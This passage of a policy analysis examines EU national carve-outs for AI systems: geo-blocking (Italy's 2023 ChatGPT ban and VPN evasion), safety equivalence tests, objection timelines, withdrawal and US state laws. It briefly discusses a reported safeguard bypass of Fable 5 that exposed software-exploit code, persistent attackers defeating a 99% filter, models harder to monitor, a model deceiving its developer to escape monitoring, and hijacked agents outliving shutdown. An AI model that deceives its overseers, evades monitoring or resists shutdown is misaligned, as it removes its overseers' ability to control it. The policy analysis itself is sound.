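A developer that runs a chatbot itself can refuse users by location. For example, Italy's data protection authority restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data on 30 March 2023, and from 1 April people in Italy could not open ChatGPT in the normal way.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished piece of software fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day, and the number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network,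 rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that programmers lost time finding a way round the block.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the headline figure suggests. On any given day, a user has only about a 2.4% chance of publishing finished software. The broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and neither did programmers without an affiliation. People who search for a VPN also may not go on to use one. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the same ban, found an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity and a rise in VPN searches that ended when the ban did. Its estimate of the fall would be too low if many Italians had evaded the block. Both studies are consistent with a block that stopped most casual users but that determined users could evade.

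The block also gave the Italian regulator leverage over OpenAI. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* lists the regulator's terms, which included a clear notice to users, a right to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. Fortune (2023) reported on 28 April that ChatGPT was back after OpenAI had met these terms. Italy obtained changes within a month, faster than France and Germany did with Tesla.

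A system fast-tracked in one EU state would have to be closed to users in the other 26. This is easy for a system that a hospital or grid operator buys, because only staff have accounts. Some people in other states would get into a public chatbot, but a few thousand VPN users would not make a national permission EU-wide.

A limit on who may use a model becomes a ban for everyone if the developer cannot enforce it user by user. The American order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that it covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

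A territorial limit fails completely once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 withheld the rights to the image-reading versions from people and companies based in the EU, but let Europeans use products that others had built with them. The files could still be downloaded. If one member state admitted a system whose developer also published the weights, the system would be available in the other 26 too, even if the permission covered only the first state.

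Even a perfect limit on access restricts only who may use a system, so an agent working for a customer in Tallinn can still send emails to Lisbon or attack a server in Vienna.

### Can a developer prove equal safety?

An equivalence test like the one for new vehicle technologies would need a way to measure how dangerous a frontier model is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) objected that an American draft law relied on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would probably take years to put in place.

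The dispute over Fable 5 illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic answered the Amazon report with something close to an equivalence test. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. This is the right comparison to make, but Anthropic ran it on its own product, for one technique, after the model had gone on sale. It does not establish what a different bypass might unlock.

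Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass is, so governments have no agreed standard for when to act. It has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed score depends on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others can find it. Until authorities accept such a scale, two of them could in good faith draw opposite conclusions from the same test results.

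Misuse is also harder to measure than accidents, because an attacker can keep trying, whereas drivers do not search for a situation in which a Tesla will crash. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Suppose 1% of attempts get through and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. In practice, the company may notice and suspend such a user, and it expects whatever slips through to be too vague to help an attacker. Still, a failure rate that is excellent for a single request may be a poor measure of protection against a persistent attacker.

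Outsiders also depend on what developers report. The open letter that Uuk describes criticizes the AI Act for resting its most demanding duties on developers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check them. The Commission is looking into reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which would make such checks more difficult.

A narrow tool is easier to test. An agent that sorts emergency patients by urgency has a definite task that nurses already do. The hospital can have the agent rank patients without showing nurses its rankings, let the nurses decide as usual, and then compare both with what happened to the patients. By the formula used for the Dutch Teslas, 3,000 patients without a dangerous mistake would rule out a rate of such mistakes above one in 1,000. A department that sees 150 patients a day would need 20 days. The hospital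 would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model, but three weeks is short enough to make that practical.

### Can other states object in time?

The vote scheduled for 15 December comes eight months after the Dutch approval of Tesla's system. The four companies in the GovAI data together released nearly four language models a month on average, which would mean about 32 in eight months. Many of these would be small variants that nobody would want to vote on, but governments would still often be voting on a version that was not the one in use.

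EU bodies have moved at a similar pace on AI. The AI Board, where member states coordinate their work on the Act, met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet again in early March. According to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), European officials had to wait from June until September to examine the strongest model on the market. By contrast, a state has 15 days to object under Article 46.

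An objection also requires information, and notification has worked poorly even where the law requires it. Developers of the most capable models have had to report serious incidents without undue delay since August 2025, but in November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU had been affected. This may be partly because the Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026. Its questions suggest that it has now begun to enforce it.

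Centralised power can be much faster. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The US government went from a report about Fable 5 to a worldwide shutdown within days, though it handled the process badly in some respects. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics and that it had received only verbal evidence, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order. Anthropic still supports a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and grounded in technical facts.

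Governments could instead vote on the conditions for a class of systems, such as triage agents, and allow new versions that meet them. Somebody would then have to judge when a new version differs enough to need a new decision. The AI Act leaves a similar question open when it exempts older systems until they undergo a "significant" change in design.

### Can anyone withdraw a deployed system?

Anthropic received the American order at 5:21 p.m. and switched off both models that night. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days later. No car recall or pesticide ban has ever taken effect so completely in one evening. In this respect, a hosted AI system suits temporary permission better than any product discussed so far.

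A temporary permission can be hard to end because its users have come to depend on it. A hospital that has run its emergency department with an AI agent for six months may have moved the staff who used to do the work. Growers also came to rely on coated seed. In 2023, programmers in Italy adapted within days to losing ChatGPT, but the tool was only four months old and few organisations had built anything around it. An authority that wants a permission to end on time should require the user to keep the old procedure running, and perhaps to switch the agent off for a day occasionally.

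Nobody can recall model weights once they have been published or stolen. In Amodei's scenario, the hijacked computers would keep running after the developer had shut down the original agents. In these cases an order to stop would come too late, as it did for the Belgian beet permits.

American legislators have moved away from requiring developers to be able to shut down their models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces this change through state bills. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. That requirement was among the most disputed parts of the bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined includes it.

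### Hospital tools and models that can do harm anywhere

The safeguards hold up very differently for different uses.

| What a state admits | Where harm would fall | Limit to one state | Comparison for a safety test | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent in a hospital | the hospital's patients | holds | nurses' decisions | easy if staff keep the old procedure |
| Agent that controls a grid | the country and connected neighbours | holds for access, not for blackouts | past operation, but large blackouts are too rare to compare | possible if operators can take over |
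| Public chatbot or coding agent | users, and victims of misuse anywhere | holds for most users | no agreed measure | within hours |
| Model with published weights | anywhere | fails | no agreed measure | impossible |

In the first row, the state bears nearly all the harm, so it has good reason to be careful, as in the worked example. If it publishes the results, its neighbours get useful evidence. An attacker abroad could steal patient records through the agent, so the risk is not entirely local, but hospitals already run that risk with ordinary software.

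A permission for a grid agent would also name one operator in one country, but neighbouring grid operators have a much stronger claim to a say in it than neighbouring health ministries do.

The harms in the last two rows can occur anywhere, so it makes sense that states cannot waive the duties on general-purpose models. A state that wanted to loosen them would have to rely on the national security exclusion.

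Some harm from AI models does not depend on their release anywhere. In September 2026, a coalition of American campaign groups wrote to the Senate about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Every carve-out modifies rules about where a product may be sold, and such rules would do little about harm from unreleased models. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover these models too.

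### American states above and below a federal floor

The United States has no binding federal safety law for frontier AI, so states have been writing their own. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, New York its RAISE Act that December, and Illinois SB 315 in 2026. CSIS found that these laws have the same core requirements as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risk of catastrophe and act to reduce it. The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws.

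The states differ most on outside evaluation. New York's legislators dropped a requirement for it after fierce opposition, and California's added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, while Illinois kept its requirement. The argument about hosting gains predicts this difference between California and Illinois, since California is home to most of the leading developers and Illinois to none. But New York hosts few of them and also dropped its requirement, so industry lobbying explains the pattern at least as well as fear that developers would leave.

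CSIS sees the states as test beds where legislators tried heavy and light versions of AI rules, and the light ones passed. This shows which rules can win a vote, but the laws are too recent to show which rules make models safer.

The federal government first moved against state AI laws in December 2025, when an executive order set up a task force to challenge them in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by House members Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have overridden state laws for three years. The draft was weaker than those laws in some respects but not others. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the privacy think tank FPF, points out that its definition of a safety incident included cases where nobody had yet been harmed, but left out those in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The Institute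 for Security and Technology worried that Congress could remove working state laws at once, while the federal tests meant to replace them would take years.

By the autumn, the debate had shifted towards federal rules that states could exceed. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a campaign group, organised the coalition letter of 16 September, which asked the Senate for a strong federal floor, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main proposals in Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws.

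| Proposal | Main tool | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | evaluations, no binding federal safety standards | independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | approval before release | independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | binding safety standards and liability for developers | government evaluators inside the companies |

Each would also let the government block dangerous models, but Congress has passed none of them. The SAFE AI Act's power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, but most of the act would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues call a very long wait given the speed of AI progress. Illinois kept outside auditing when the larger states gave it up, and a White House task force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

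All these state laws are stricter than whatever federal rule exists. Like Denmark's nitrite limits, they support the claim that stricter states can pull a common rule upwards. They are not evidence of what happens when one state can go below the common rule, as a fast track would allow.

### Did developers choose where to release because of the rules?

GovAI identified 68 cases in which a company delayed or withheld a model in the EU or the UK, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Meta held back about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. Across all the companies, the figures were 11% in the EU and 7% in the UK, although the two have similar data protection laws. GovAI attributes the difference to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. Slow answers from regulators may therefore have limited Europe's access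 to models as much as strict ones did, and a national exception would not produce answers any faster.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed model releases. In the first five months of 2026, the companies it studied withheld no publicly released model from the EU or the UK. The data end in May 2026, before the Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models, so a deterrent effect might still appear. The US government caused the largest interruption since then, and no European carve-out could have prevented it.

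Evidence that developers chose between member states is harder to find, and it concerns where they set up their companies, not where they released their products. Under EU data protection law, a firm established in one state deals mainly with that state's authority. OpenAI had set up in Ireland before Italy's authority issued a second order against it and fined it in November 2024. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court annulled that order in March 2026 on grounds of jurisdiction alone, without examining the alleged breaches. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, argues that this system gives firms a reason to settle in one country.

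Ireland also offers low taxes, an English-speaking workforce and the European offices of most large American technology companies, so OpenAI's choice to base itself there proves little about whether Irish regulators are lenient. But Italy, which had forced changes to ChatGPT within a month in 2023, lost its second case because OpenAI had moved its legal address to Ireland.
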